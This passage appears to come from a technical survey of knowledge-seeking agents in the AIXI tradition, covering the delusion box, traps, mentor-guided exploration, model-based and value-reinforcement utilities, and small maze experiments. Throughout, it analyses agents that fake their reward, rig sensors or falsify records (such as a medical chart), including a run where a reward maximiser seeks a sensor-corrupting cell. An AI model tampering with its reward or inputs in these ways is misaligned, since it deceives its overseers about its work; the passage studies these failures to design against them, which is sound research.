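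Other questions become unanswerable because the agent missed its chance. Suppose a sealed letter contains either "yes" or "no", and it burns before the agent opens it. If nothing else depends on the letter, the agent will remain uncertain by 1 bit, and no action can reduce this uncertainty. As Cohen and colleagues note, the information an agent can still obtain goes to zero, while its remaining uncertainty in general does not. Counterfactual prediction therefore covers only actions the agent could still take, and the agent may never know what would have happened if it had opened the letter.

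### Why a known trap has no value

The 2013 paper also shows that the information seeker avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. Suppose that pulling a lever drops the agent into a sealed pit, where it sees only darkness whatever it does. Once the agent is in the pit, every environment it considers possible makes the same prediction for every action. All the divergences are zero, so the rest of the agent's life is worth 0 bits, which is less than the value of opening any door it has not yet opened. A reward maximiser, by contrast, would enter the pit if doing so gave it a reward of 1 in every cycle.

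The pit is worthless to the agent because there is nothing to learn there, not because the agent can't leave. An information seeker would let itself be locked in a library forever if it expected to learn more there than outside.

The agent must also know that the lever opens a pit. If it only suspects this, pulling the lever will teach it something. Suppose the lever opens the pit with probability $p$ and otherwise does nothing. The expected information from pulling it is the entropy of that outcome, but with probability $p$ the agent loses everything else it could have learned. The table leaves out the time it takes to pull the lever.

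| Probability of a pit | Information from pulling the lever | Pulling beats never pulling if the rest of the world offers less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 9/10 | 0.47 bits | 0.52 bits |
| 99/100 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 1 | 0 bits | No such amount |

A patient agent does even better by learning everything else first and pulling the lever last. The more certain it is that the lever opens a pit, the longer it will prefer other experiments, but it will still have some reason to pull the lever unless it is completely certain. An agent that considers every computable environment possible can never be completely certain about a lever it has not pulled.

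### Why enough exploration ends in destruction

Most reinforcement learning research sets such dangers aside by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake. Cohen and colleagues dropped this assumption and asked what happens to a reward maximiser that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. Such agents exist. Catt (2022) explains in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no agent can satisfy the strong form of asymptotic optimality applies only to deterministic agents, and an agent that sometimes acts at random can satisfy it.

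Asymptotic optimality does not by itself protect an agent from traps. The standard compares the agent with the best behaviour possible from its current position, so a trapped agent still meets it if no behaviour could do better from there.

Cohen and colleagues start with a lemma they call "Try Everything". Under this lemma, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out any computable plan of limited length infinitely often from any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose instead that the agent has carried out the plan 100 times and never will again. There is a computable environment that has matched the true one so far, but gives the maximum reward forever after the 101st attempt. The agent's history would be the same in both environments, so it would miss this reward if the second environment were real. The definition requires asymptotic optimality in every computable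 environment, so the agent would not meet it.

The proof needs Cohen and colleagues' "No Heaven" assumption, that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum. If it did, the agent could safely ignore the possibility of something better.

Suppose each attempt at the plan has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, say 1 per cent. The agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is then at most $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 per cent, and it shrinks to zero as the attempts continue. Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if no recognisable opportunity to cause it with some fixed probability keeps recurring. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker version, in which such opportunities may keep recurring but not at a regular rate.

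If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either is destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation because a capable agent in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself. Backup copies alone would not change this, because an agent that could still delete all of them would eventually try. The theorem does not define destruction, and it also applies to other events, such as the burning of the only library.

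AIXI can avoid this fate because it may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. As a boy, one of them could not rule out that he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, although not knowing bothered him.

### Does the argument cover knowledge seekers?

The theorems concern agents judged by reward, so they do not directly cover a pure knowledge seeker. However, Cohen and colleagues say that the "Try Everything" lemma also holds for BayesExp and Inq, even if heaven is within reach. These two agents seek reward but explore as a knowledge seeker does.

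The proof also seems to carry over to an information seeker that discounts the future and considers every computable environment possible. It would use an environment that shows something unexpected after the 101st attempt, instead of one that gives the maximum reward. Until the agent makes that attempt, no observation can distinguish this environment from the true one, so their relative weights stay the same. The expected information gain from the 101st attempt therefore never falls below some positive minimum. But the value of the agent's best plan shrinks to zero, so if the opportunity keeps recurring, the agent must eventually make the attempt.

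On this argument, the information seeker postpones a suspected trap but does not avoid it forever. Suppose it thinks there is one chance in a thousand that jumping off a cliff will let it fly, and that otherwise the jump will end its existence. It then expects to gain about 0.011 bits of information from jumping. The agent will stay away from the edge while it can learn more than that elsewhere, and will jump when it can't. It jumps because it values information, which is also why it learns about actions a reward maximiser would ignore.

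This may take an extremely long time, since the argument doesn't limit how long the rest of the world stays interesting. An agent with a finite lifetime might never reach that point. Designers could also give the agent a smaller model class in which the jump is fatal in every environment. The agent would then have nothing to learn from jumping, but it could never discover that the designers were wrong.

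### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues respond with an agent called Mentee, which leaves its exploration to a mentor, for example a human. Most of the time, Mentee takes the action that maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs. Sometimes it lets the mentor choose, with a probability $\beta$ that depends on how much it expects to learn:

$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge 1}\;\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\;\frac{\eta}{m}\,V_{m,k}\Big\}$$

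Here $V_{m,k}$ is the information about the environment and the mentor's habits that Mentee expected, $k$ cycles ago, to gain from following the mentor for $m$ cycles. The constant $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee asks for help. The fractions in front add up to 1, so $\beta$ cannot exceed 1. Because $\beta$ counts expectations from recent cycles, Mentee has a chance to follow the mentor for all $m$ cycles once it has started.

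Because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty about the environment and the mentor, its total information gain is limited and $\beta$ must go to zero. As it does, Mentee comes to predict accurately what would happen if it followed the mentor. If its effective horizon stays bounded, its long-run value is therefore at least as high as the mentor's and may be higher.

This is a weaker guarantee than asymptotic optimality because Mentee may never discover a good option that the mentor would not try. Its exploration is also only as safe as the mentor. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee might still destroy itself while acting alone if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

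Mentee was tested in a grid of 10 by 10 cells. Some cells contained dispensers that paid a reward of 1 three quarters of the time, and each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per cycle forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. The comparison favours Mentee, because the other agents had no such mentor.

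A commenter on the post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* asked why the paper did not recommend Bayes-optimal agents such as AIXI, which can stop exploring when exploration becomes too risky. The reply was that a Bayes-optimal agent's prior determines how much it explores, and that almost any behaviour is Bayes-optimal under some prior. Such an agent may therefore take too many risks or learn too little, and a mentor could also help it.

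Mentee uses information gain only to decide when to ask for help, and otherwise it maximises reward. If it learned that it had a delusion box, it would have the same reason to use the box as any other reward maximiser. A pure knowledge seeker could not delegate exploration in this way without handing over all its actions, because everything it does is exploration.

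## Do other objectives resist self-delusion, and can knowledge-seeking be joined to a task?

Knowledge-seeking is not strictly the only non-trivial goal that an agent cannot fake, although Orseau suspected it might be. Ring and Orseau's own definitions allow another. An agent's history contains the programs it sends to the delusion box, so a designer could write a utility function that counts the reward only in cycles when the box leaves the observation unchanged. Such an agent would gain nothing by faking its reward. But the designer has to know beforehand which part of the action controls the box, and a real agent could corrupt its inputs in many other ways, such as holding a piece of paper in front of its camera. Other researchers have looked for ways to give an agent an ordinary goal without listing every kind of tampering to rule out.

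### Scoring the world instead of the view

Hibbard considered Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker too specialised to be a general remedy. He noticed that he judged how things were going by what he believed, not by what he saw. For example, he couldn't see or hear his dogs as he wrote, so he concluded that they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Watching a film would change what he saw but not his beliefs about the dogs.

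His model-based utility functions copy this in two steps. The agent first picks the program $\lambda(h)$ that best explains its history $h$, weighing each program's prior weight $\rho(q)$ against the probability $P(h\mid q)$ that the program gives to the history. It then works out which hidden states $z$ that program may have passed through, and averages the utility over them:

$$\lambda(h)=\arg\max_q P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)\qquad\qquad u(h)=\sum_z P\big(z\mid h,\lambda(h)\big)\,u_\lambda(h,z)$$

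The history includes the agent's actions, so the agent can learn that some actions make its observations worthless as evidence. Suppose its task is to repair a lamp, and it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the lamp already works. Ring and Orseau's goal seeker can program the box to show it three green lamps, and it will then count the job as done. A model-based agent that did the same would attribute the green lamps to its own program. It would still think the lamp had a 5 per cent chance of working, so its utility would remain 0.05.

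Hibbard illustrates the idea with two small worlds. In one, a switch keeps its position for four cycles and then takes a random one, and the agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts the next position. An agent that watches the switch knows the next position in three cycles out of four and guesses in the fourth, so its average utility is 3/4 · 1 + 1/4 · 1/2 = 0.875. If it leaves the box on, it loses track of the switch and its average falls to 0.5. The prediction seeker has almost the same task, but it uses the box because its utility refers to the next observation rather than the switch.

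In the other world, the agent has to infer a variable it never sees from two it does. The three variables follow a repeating pattern, with a 1 per cent chance of a disruption in each cycle. If the agent looked away for 100 cycles, there would be only a 37 per cent chance that no disruption had occurred, so it keeps watching.

These agents have a reason to observe the world only as often as they need to. In the world with the switch, one look after each random move is enough, so the agent loses nothing by running the box in the other three cycles. Hibbard points out that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations. A knowledge seeker with nothing left to learn is equally indifferent to using the box. The model-based agent's indifference does less harm, though, because it would continue its task even without observing the world.

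A more serious weakness of the approach is that the designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only describe what the function should refer to and hope that the description fits something in the model. For chess, they can program the whole model in advance. In the physical world, they might identify a person by name, address and photographs, and define the utility as 1 when that person is healthy. Hibbard says that a model-based utility function is impossible for an environment the designers know nothing about.

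A description can also fit the wrong thing. If the agent's model contains both a person's health and the reading on their medical chart, and the description matches the chart, the agent will falsify the chart. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepted that the agent needs an accurate model, but replied that an inaccurate one would cause simpler and worse failures, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves. This reply doesn't cover the medical chart, because the agent's model may be accurate while its utility function refers to the wrong part of that model.

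### Treating reward as evidence

Designers may be unable to describe a goal such as making people happy, but they can reward an agent when they like the result. Everitt and Hutter therefore let the agent infer its goal from the reward in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that a true utility function exists and that the reward is evidence about it. The agent tries to bring about states of the world with high true utility.

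The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B(s\mid a)$ and $B(r\mid s)$ are its predictions of the state $s$ that action $a$ leads to and of the reward $r$ it will receive there, including any effects of tampering. $C(u)$ is its probability that $u$ is the true utility function, and $C(u\mid s,r)$ is that probability after it receives the reward. To value an action, the agent averages the utility of each state over the candidate functions, and then averages the result over the states and rewards it expects:

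$$\bar u(s,r)=\sum_u u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)\qquad\qquad V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,\bar u(s,r)$$

On its own, this change has no effect. When the agent receives reward $r$ in state $s$, it rules out every utility function that does not assign $r$ to $s$. The average utility of $s$ under the remaining functions is then $r$, so the agent values each action exactly as a reward maximiser would.

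A chess example shows how the agent cheats by manufacturing evidence for the goal that is easier to reach. The agent can reach a neutral position or lose the game. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth +1; the neutral position is worth 0 under both. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its reward sensor at 1, the reward fits only the second function. The agent becomes certain that losing was the aim, so it values this plan at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position.

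To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter allow only actions for which the two sets of beliefs predict the same rewards. For a lost game, $C$ predicts a reward of 1 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. If the agent fixes the sensor at 1, $B$ predicts a reward of 1 for certain, so the agent may not fix it. Everitt and Hutter compare the rule to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing milk should change your belief about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not. Deciding to look while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes would change it.

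They prove that under this rule the reward drops out of the value of an action:

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

Losing honestly is now worth 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. It can still learn from the rewards it receives, but it can no longer plan to receive misleading ones. In a test with 20 states, a reward maximiser always chose a state with a rigged sensor and collected the highest reward of 3. Under most settings, the rule let the constrained agent choose only honest states. Both agents could move directly to any state, so the test mostly confirms the algebra.

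The rule still permits some tampering. In the neutral position, both utility functions predict a reward of 0, so the agent may fix its sensor at 0. It has no incentive to do so, and Everitt and Hutter assume that sensors do not become corrupted by accident. Their theorem covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

The designers must supply a range of candidate utility functions and make the two sets of beliefs agree in honest states, for example by finding a few states in which they are sure that the sensor works. They must also choose the candidates carefully. A utility function that values the reward signal itself will fit every reward the agent receives, rigged or not, so no evidence can refute it. If the agent gives that function enough weight, it will have an incentive to rig the sensor. Everitt and Hutter suggest using only functions that ignore the state of the sensor,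 but the designers then need a way to tell the sensor apart from the rest of the world.

### How much of Orseau's suggestion survives

The table compares what designers have to provide for each kind of agent.

| Objective | What raises the agent's utility | What the designers must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | Learning which environment is real | A model class and a prior |
| Model-based utility | A better state of the world, according to the agent's model | The same, and a description that fits the right part of the model |
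| Value reinforcement learning | A better state of the world, according to a goal inferred from rewards | Predictions of states and rewards, candidate goals, and a rule that limits the agent's actions |

The information seeker also depends on its model class, which must contain the true environment. But it can start with a badly mistaken view of the world because it gains utility by correcting that view, whereas a model-based agent with a mistaken view may work hard at the wrong thing. The information seeker's goal also doesn't refer to lamps, people or chess positions, so it needs no description that could fit the wrong object. Orseau's suggestion is more plausible in this narrower form: seeking knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal that resists the delusion box without anyone having to describe part of the world.

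The mathematics of AIXI gives knowledge no special status among goals. Wyeth and Hutter say their general version of AIXI covers the earlier proposals of Orseau and Hibbard, and they suggest that AI alignment may need a utility function that users can specify. If the agent discounts the future, any utility that is bounded in each cycle meets their continuity requirement. Bounded model-based utilities therefore qualify, as do information gain with a finite model class and an ordinary discounted sum of rewards. Their theorem thus guarantees a best policy for agents whether or not they use the delusion box.

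The agent's behavior also depends on how its designers interpret a history that breaks off. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. A dangerous action gives 2, but each time there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first cycle has a weight of 1/2, and each later cycle counts half as much as the one before. Always playing safe is worth 1. If a break means death, always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent would avoid the danger. If a break only means that the agent cannot predict what follows, and it assumes the lowest possible reward of 1 from then on, always taking the risk is worth 4/3, so the agent would seek the danger.

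### Taking turns between work and exploration

A pure knowledge seeker does no assigned work. It might take a broken lamp apart to find out why the lamp failed, but it would have no reason to repair the lamp once it understood the fault. Researchers have therefore built agents that work for a reward and explore like an information seeker.

BayesExp, an agent from Lattimore's doctoral thesis, switches between two plans. Aslanides describes one as the plan that would earn the most reward according to the agent's beliefs, and the other as the plan that would gain the most information. If the expected information gain exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, which falls slowly towards zero, the agent follows the information plan for a whole effective horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of the reward plan and checks again.

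The agent has to explore for that long because some discoveries come only at the end of a long path. Leike gives the example of a corridor that may become unlocked at some unknown time. The agent can find out whether this has happened only by walking all the way down the corridor.

The total time spent exploring is limited because the agent can gain only as much information as it lacked at the start. Each burst of exploration that begins before cycle $t$ has an expected gain of more than $\varepsilon_t$. If the prior has finite entropy and $H_t$ is the length of a burst in cycle $t$, then, averaged over the environments the agent considers possible:

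$$\text{cycles spent exploring up to } t\;\le\;H_t\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{\varepsilon_t}$$

An agent facing three closed rooms starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. With a threshold of 0.05 bits and a discount of 0.9 per cycle, each burst of exploration lasts 29 cycles, and the agent will explore on average at most 60 times, or 1,740 cycles in total. If the threshold falls slowly enough that the bound on exploration cycles grows more slowly than $t$, the agent spends a shrinking share of its cycles exploring. Leike's theorem is that, under this condition, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal. It may still sacrifice a whole horizon of reward each time it explores, but it does so less and less often.

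Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, replaced the threshold with a lottery. Their agent, Inq, considers expeditions of every length $m$, including those it could have started $k$ cycles ago. In each cycle, it takes the next step of such an expedition with probability

$$\rho_{m,k}=\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\;\eta\,V_{m,k}\Big\}$$

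As in Mentee's rule, $V_{m,k}$ is the information gain the agent expected at the start of the expedition, and $\eta$ sets how readily it explores. Inq does the exploring itself, and when the lottery selects no expedition, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

Suppose that $\eta$ is 1 and that opening a door takes one cycle and yields 1 bit. Inq opens the door with probability 1/2, the upper limit for expeditions of one cycle. If the best discovery left yields only 0.01 bits, the probability is 1 per cent. Longer expeditions are much less likely, because Inq never commits to one and must randomly select its next step again in every cycle. It completes a given expedition of two cycles with a probability of at most 1/144, and one of ten cycles with a probability of about 1 in $10^{30}$, unless other plans require the same actions. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may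 seem inefficient. But if Inq were committed to finishing long expeditions, its expected reward would drop sharply every time it started one.

Inq satisfies the strong form of asymptotic optimality in every computable environment, provided that it does not become ever more farsighted. Before this result, nobody knew whether any agent could. In 10-by-10 grids with one reward dispenser, an approximate version of Inq performed about as well as BayesExp and a Thompson-sampling agent. In 20-by-20 grids, it again performed about as well as BayesExp but beat the Thompson sampler. When the Thompson sampler drew a hypothesis that placed the dispenser beyond its planning horizon of six cycles, it moved at random, while the other two agents always had a reason to visit new cells.

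BayesExp and Inq may also study things that have nothing to do with their task. For example, an agent that has to repair a lamp may study the pattern of bricks in a wall, which may contain many bits of information that don't help with the repair. In *Exploration Potential*, Leike (2016) proposed a measure of exploration that accounts for the problem's reward structure and showed that it gives a necessary and sufficient condition for asymptotic optimality.

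All of these guarantees concern the reward the agent receives, which a delusion box can fake. With a working box, the best achievable value is the maximum reward in every cycle, and Inq's value converges to this. So if the box stays within reach and honest work always yields clearly less than the maximum, Inq will end up faking its reward almost all the time. BayesExp will do so on average. AIXI may stop exploring before it finds the box, but agents that explore like a knowledge seeker will find it.

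### Adding reward and information together

A designer could instead add the two quantities and let the agent maximise the sum:

$$u = r + \lambda\cdot\text{information gain}$$

The constant $\lambda$ is the value of one bit. The information term does not keep the agent away from the box. This follows from the definitions, but it is not a published theorem.

Suppose repairing lamps gives the agent a genuine reward of 0.5 per cycle and teaches it nothing. Opening the door to the room that contains either the garden or the wall gives a reward of 0 and 1 bit of information. The agent knows how its delusion box works, and $\lambda$ is 1.

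| Action | Reward received | Information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair lamps honestly | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Repair lamps, fake the reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Open the door honestly | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Open the door, fake the whole observation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Open the door, fake only the reward | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The agent opens the door and fakes the reward but leaves its view of the room unchanged, so it learns what is really in the room while receiving a false report about its work. Once it knows what is in the room, every action with a faked reward is worth 1 and honest repair is worth 0.5, so it never has a reason to repair another lamp. Changing $\lambda$ makes no difference. For example, if a bit is worth 100, opening the door honestly is worth 100 and opening it with a faked reward is worth 101.

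The true reward may itself contain information, for example if it reveals a fault in the lamp that the agent's camera misses. Overwriting the reward would lose that information. An agent that looks one cycle ahead will leave the reward alone if $\lambda$ times the information it would lose exceeds the extra reward from faking it. With the numbers above, the true reward would have to provide more than half a bit of information. If the agent starts with 3 bits of uncertainty, this can happen in at most six cycles on average, while faking the reward gains half a point in every cycle for as long as the agent exists. If the observation has room, the agent may not have to choose, because the box can display the true reward in a corner of the image and put a 1 where the agent's utility function reads the reward.

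The information term also fades as the agent learns. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that exploration bonuses based on information gain converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about its environment's dynamics and rewards. This is normally an advantage, because the agent stops exploring and gets on with its task. But if the environment contains a delusion box, the agent becomes an ordinary reward maximiser that already knows how to use the box.

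Information gain therefore protects only the observations from which the agent can learn, and any reward added to it stays as easy to fake as before. A designer could replace the reward with a model-based utility. Hibbard suggested a similar design in which the agent would alternate between learning and pursuing its model-based goal, perhaps depending on how accurate its predictions were. Faking its observations would then help the agent neither learn nor achieve its goal, but the designers would again have to describe the goal correctly.

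Designers could also assign the agent a question instead of a task. An agent that seeks information only about why a certain lamp failed gains nothing from faked readings and needs no reward. The designers would still have to identify the lamp in the agent's model, and someone else would have to do the repair.

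## Does the resistance hold when the ideal agent is made computable?

The arguments that a knowledge seeker resists self-delusion assume an ideal agent that compares every possible plan, weighs every computable environment and knows in advance what any program it writes will output. No computer can do this, so a real knowledge seeker would have to approximate, and its approximations could bring back faults that the ideal agent doesn't have.

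### How closely a program can approach the ideal

Leike and Hutter consider a theoretical ideal useless unless an ordinary program can at least approach it. They therefore require it to be limit computable, meaning that some program produces estimates that eventually settle on the right answer. One can stop the program at any time and use its latest estimate, but nobody can tell in general how close that estimate is.

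Leike and Hutter proved that, for agents with finite lifetimes, the entropy seeker and the information seeker both have limit-computable versions whose value is within any chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable. An exactly optimal knowledge seeker is harder to compute because it has to decide which of two actions is better, and if they are equally good, the estimates of their values may swap places forever. An agent that accepts any action within the margin can stop comparing. Leike and Hutter also showed that a program with access to an oracle for the halting problem could approach the exactly optimal agents. They expect that this result cannot be improved. AIXI is also limit computable within a margin, so by this standard a near-optimal knowledge seeker is no harder to compute than a near-optimal reward maximiser.

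Programs that stop producing output can mislead an entropy seeker, as Leike and Hutter show with an example of two environments. Rescaling the agent's probabilities prevents this, and the rescaled prior is still limit computable. A more thorough fix would be to remove every program that eventually stops producing output. But Leike and Hutter proved that the resulting prior is not limit computable for at least some choices of universal computer, because one would have to know which programs keep producing output forever.

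The margin also weakens the protection against the delusion box, although Leike and Hutter do not discuss this. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 bits and the best remaining plan would yield 0.08, every plan is within the margin, including one in which the agent shows itself a red lamp for the rest of its life. A smaller margin only postpones the point at which this happens. The theorem also guarantees nothing about the agent's actions if it has to act before its estimates have settled.

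### Knowledge seekers in a small maze

Aslanides wrote AIXIjs, a program that runs simplified versions of these agents in a web browser, and used it to run the first experiments comparing them. Each agent starts in the corner of a 10-by-10 maze. It can move in four directions or stand still, and it senses only its reward and whether each neighbouring cell is a wall. One cell contains a dispenser, which gives a large reward three quarters of the time and otherwise looks like an empty cell. Aslanides ran each agent 50 times for 200 cycles, with a discount factor of 0.99 per cycle.

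The agents used one of two model classes. With the narrow one, the agent knows the maze's layout and is uncertain only about where the single dispenser is, so it has at most 100 hypotheses. With the richer one, the agent must also discover the layout, and it treats each cell as a separate unknown that may be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. The richer model keeps separate counts for each cell instead of listing every possible maze, because the list would not fit in a laptop's memory. Even a 6 by 6 grid that contains only walls and empty space allows $2^{36}$ mazes, or about 70 billion.

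The table shows the average percentage of reachable cells that each agent had visited by the end, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Agent | Richer model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeker (KL-KSA) | 98.8 ± 0.9 | 77.2 ± 20.6 |
| Entropy seeker (Square-KSA) | 86.9 ± 7.8 | 66.2 ± 27.4 |
| Entropy seeker (Shannon-KSA) | 72.7 ± 10.0 | 65.9 ± 29.6 |

With the richer model, the information seeker is clearly ahead, and it had visited more than 90 per cent of the maze after 100 cycles. With the narrow model, the two agents' runs overlap heavily. Over 50 runs, the averages are uncertain by about 3 points for the information seeker and 4 for Square-KSA, so the gap of 11 points is probably real, but a single run is weak evidence of which agent is better. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, the published version of this work, describes the information seeker's lead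 with the narrow model as marginal.

Part of that lead comes from random movement rather than from seeking knowledge. With the narrow model, an agent learns where the dispenser is from its first reward and has nothing left to learn. Every action is then worth zero to the information seeker, so it chooses at random and sometimes enters cells it has not seen. The entropy seekers stay at the dispenser, whose irregular rewards are the only noise left and are worth 0.81 bits per cycle to Shannon-KSA. With the richer model, finding one dispenser reveals nothing about the other cells, so the information seeker keeps exploring on purpose.

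In another experiment, Aslanides put a cell that produced random observations next to the starting position. Both entropy seekers stayed with the noise and stopped exploring, while the information seeker explored as usual. This is the clearest practical confirmation of the theory, but the agents' models could represent the cell as random, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model can't do this.

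The maze is also an undemanding test of learning. Cohen and colleagues, who later used the same software, remark that good exploration in such a grid just means visiting new cells. In the thesis, both entropy seekers collected more reward than the reward maximiser when they used the narrow model, although Aslanides expected the reward maximiser to do at least as well as any other agent with the same beliefs. Letting the reward maximiser simulate 2,000 futures per decision instead of 600 made little difference. Aslanides thought a programming error was implausible and left the result unexplained.

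### What the software had to approximate

For each decision, the agents simulated 600 possible futures and looked six cycles ahead. With five actions available, there are $5^6$, or 15,625, sequences of six actions, and each action might be followed by different observations. The planner therefore samples only a small part of the possibilities and concentrates on those that look promising. With a discount of 0.99, the first six cycles carry only about 6 per cent of the weight that the agent's utility function gives to the future.

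A knowledge seeker that plans only six steps ahead will not fetch a key from ten cells away, no matter how much it could learn in the room the key opens. If it finds nothing to learn within those six steps, it values all its actions equally, including any that would fake its observations. This can happen while most of the world is still unknown to it.

The planner also needs to know how large the utility can get. At each step of a simulated future, it picks the action $a$ with the highest score:

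$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m\,(u_{\max}-u_{\min})}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the estimated value of taking action $a$ after the history $h$, and $m$ is the number of cycles the agent looks ahead. $T$ is the number of times the simulations have reached a given point. The first term favours actions that have done well so far, and the second favours actions that the planner has rarely tried. The constant $C$ sets the balance between them.

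Shannon-KSA's utility has no upper limit, so Aslanides had to set one and chose 1,000 bits. A plan worth 8 bits over six cycles then contributes only 8/6,000, or about 0.001, to the first term. If $C$ is 1 and the planner has spread 600 simulations evenly over the five actions, the second term is about 0.23. The estimated value of each action therefore has almost no effect on the search. A much lower limit would cause the opposite problem, because a single improbable observation could dominate the search. Aslanides thinks this scaling problem may explain why Shannon-KSA did worse than Square-KSA with the richer model. If so, Shannon-KSA's score reflects a weakness of the planner as well as the agent's attraction to noise.

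Aslanides assumed that the information seeker's gain in one cycle is never negative. This is true of the first observation if all hypotheses start out equally likely, but later observations can have a negative gain, as the second look through the frosted pane does. The error probably has little effect on the results, because the planner compares average gains, which are never negative.

A more important approximation is of the gain itself, because calculating the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the whole maze would take too long with the richer model. The software instead takes the estimated probability that each cell contains a dispenser, rescales these probabilities to sum to 1, and calculates the entropy of the result. Aslanides considers this reasonable because the measure falls to zero in a maze with one dispenser if the agent visits every cell often enough. But if the agent knew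 that two particular cells contained dispensers and the rest did not, the measure would still give it 1 bit of uncertainty.

The substitute can even make the agent avoid information. This example applies the formula but does not appear in the thesis. One cell has a 55 per cent chance of containing a dispenser and another has a 1 per cent chance. A test is equally likely to prove that the first cell contains a dispenser or to reduce its chance to 10 per cent. The true expected information gain is about 0.76 bits. On the substitute measure, however, the agent's uncertainty rises from 0.13 bits to an average of 0.26, so the agent would prefer not to run the test.

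The argument against faking observations depends on the agent never expecting to lose by learning more. This holds for an agent that follows the true measure, but it did not hold for the agent that explored 98.8 per cent of the maze. The proof of resistance therefore does not cover that agent, although its success shows that the substitute worked well in this maze.

The information seeker also needs more computation than a reward maximiser, because it has to calculate the entropy of its beliefs at every step of every simulated future. Aslanides estimates that its planning time grows with the square of the number of hypotheses, while a reward maximiser's grows only in proportion to that number. With 100 hypotheses, this would make the information seeker up to 100 times slower. The estimate seems too pessimistic, because updating the beliefs takes one pass through the hypotheses and calculating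 their entropy takes another, which should only about double the time. The number of hypotheses is the greater obstacle, since it grows exponentially with the size of the maze if the agent has to list them all.

### The only run with corrupted inputs

Aslanides ran one experiment on tampering. The maze contained a cell that would alter the agent's sensors so that every later observation came with the highest reward the software could handle, about $10^{16}$. The reward maximiser searched for the dispenser as usual until this cell was within six steps, then went straight to the cell. After altering its sensors, it pursued nothing else.

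That run included no knowledge seeker, and the published paper contains no experiment on tampering, so neither work tested a knowledge seeker with a delusion box. The altered cell was also simpler than Ring and Orseau's box, because it changed only the reward and the agent could not choose what to show itself.

The theory predicts what an information seeker with the narrow model would have done if it knew the effect of the cell. In that model, the dispenser's position is the only unknown, and the reward is the only evidence about it. If 64 positions were equally likely, the agent would have 6 bits left to learn, and it could learn none of them after entering the cell. It should therefore stay away as long as it can see something to learn nearby. Once it found the dispenser, it would wander at random and might step into the cell by accident, which would take away nothing it valued but leave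 its designers with an agent whose sensors are useless.

### A coin that the agent cannot describe

The theorems about the information seeker assume that the true environment is in its model class. AIXI considers every computable environment, but a computable agent has to use a smaller class. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that are themselves computations inside their environment. It proves that such an agent has a finite capacity, always smaller than the environment's. The environment may still follow simple rules. One of the paper's examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent inside such a world might be able to store the rules, but it could not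 store the state of every cell.

A coin shows what can go wrong when the truth is missing from the model class. An information seeker believes that a coin lands heads either 30 or 70 per cent of the time, and considers both equally likely. The coin is actually fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 70 per cent by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3, so the agent's beliefs depend only on how many more heads than tails it has seen:

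$$\frac{w(0.7)}{w(0.3)}=\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{\text{heads}-\text{tails}}$$

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) analyses this kind of case for any pair of biases $p$ and $1-p$. The log odds follow a random walk that is equally likely to go up or down at each step. With probability 1, the learner comes arbitrarily close to certainty in each hypothesis infinitely often, so its beliefs never settle.

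That result concerns a learner that only watches. Its implications for a knowledge seeker follow from the formula for expected information gain. The table shows how much KL-KSA expects to learn from the next flip.

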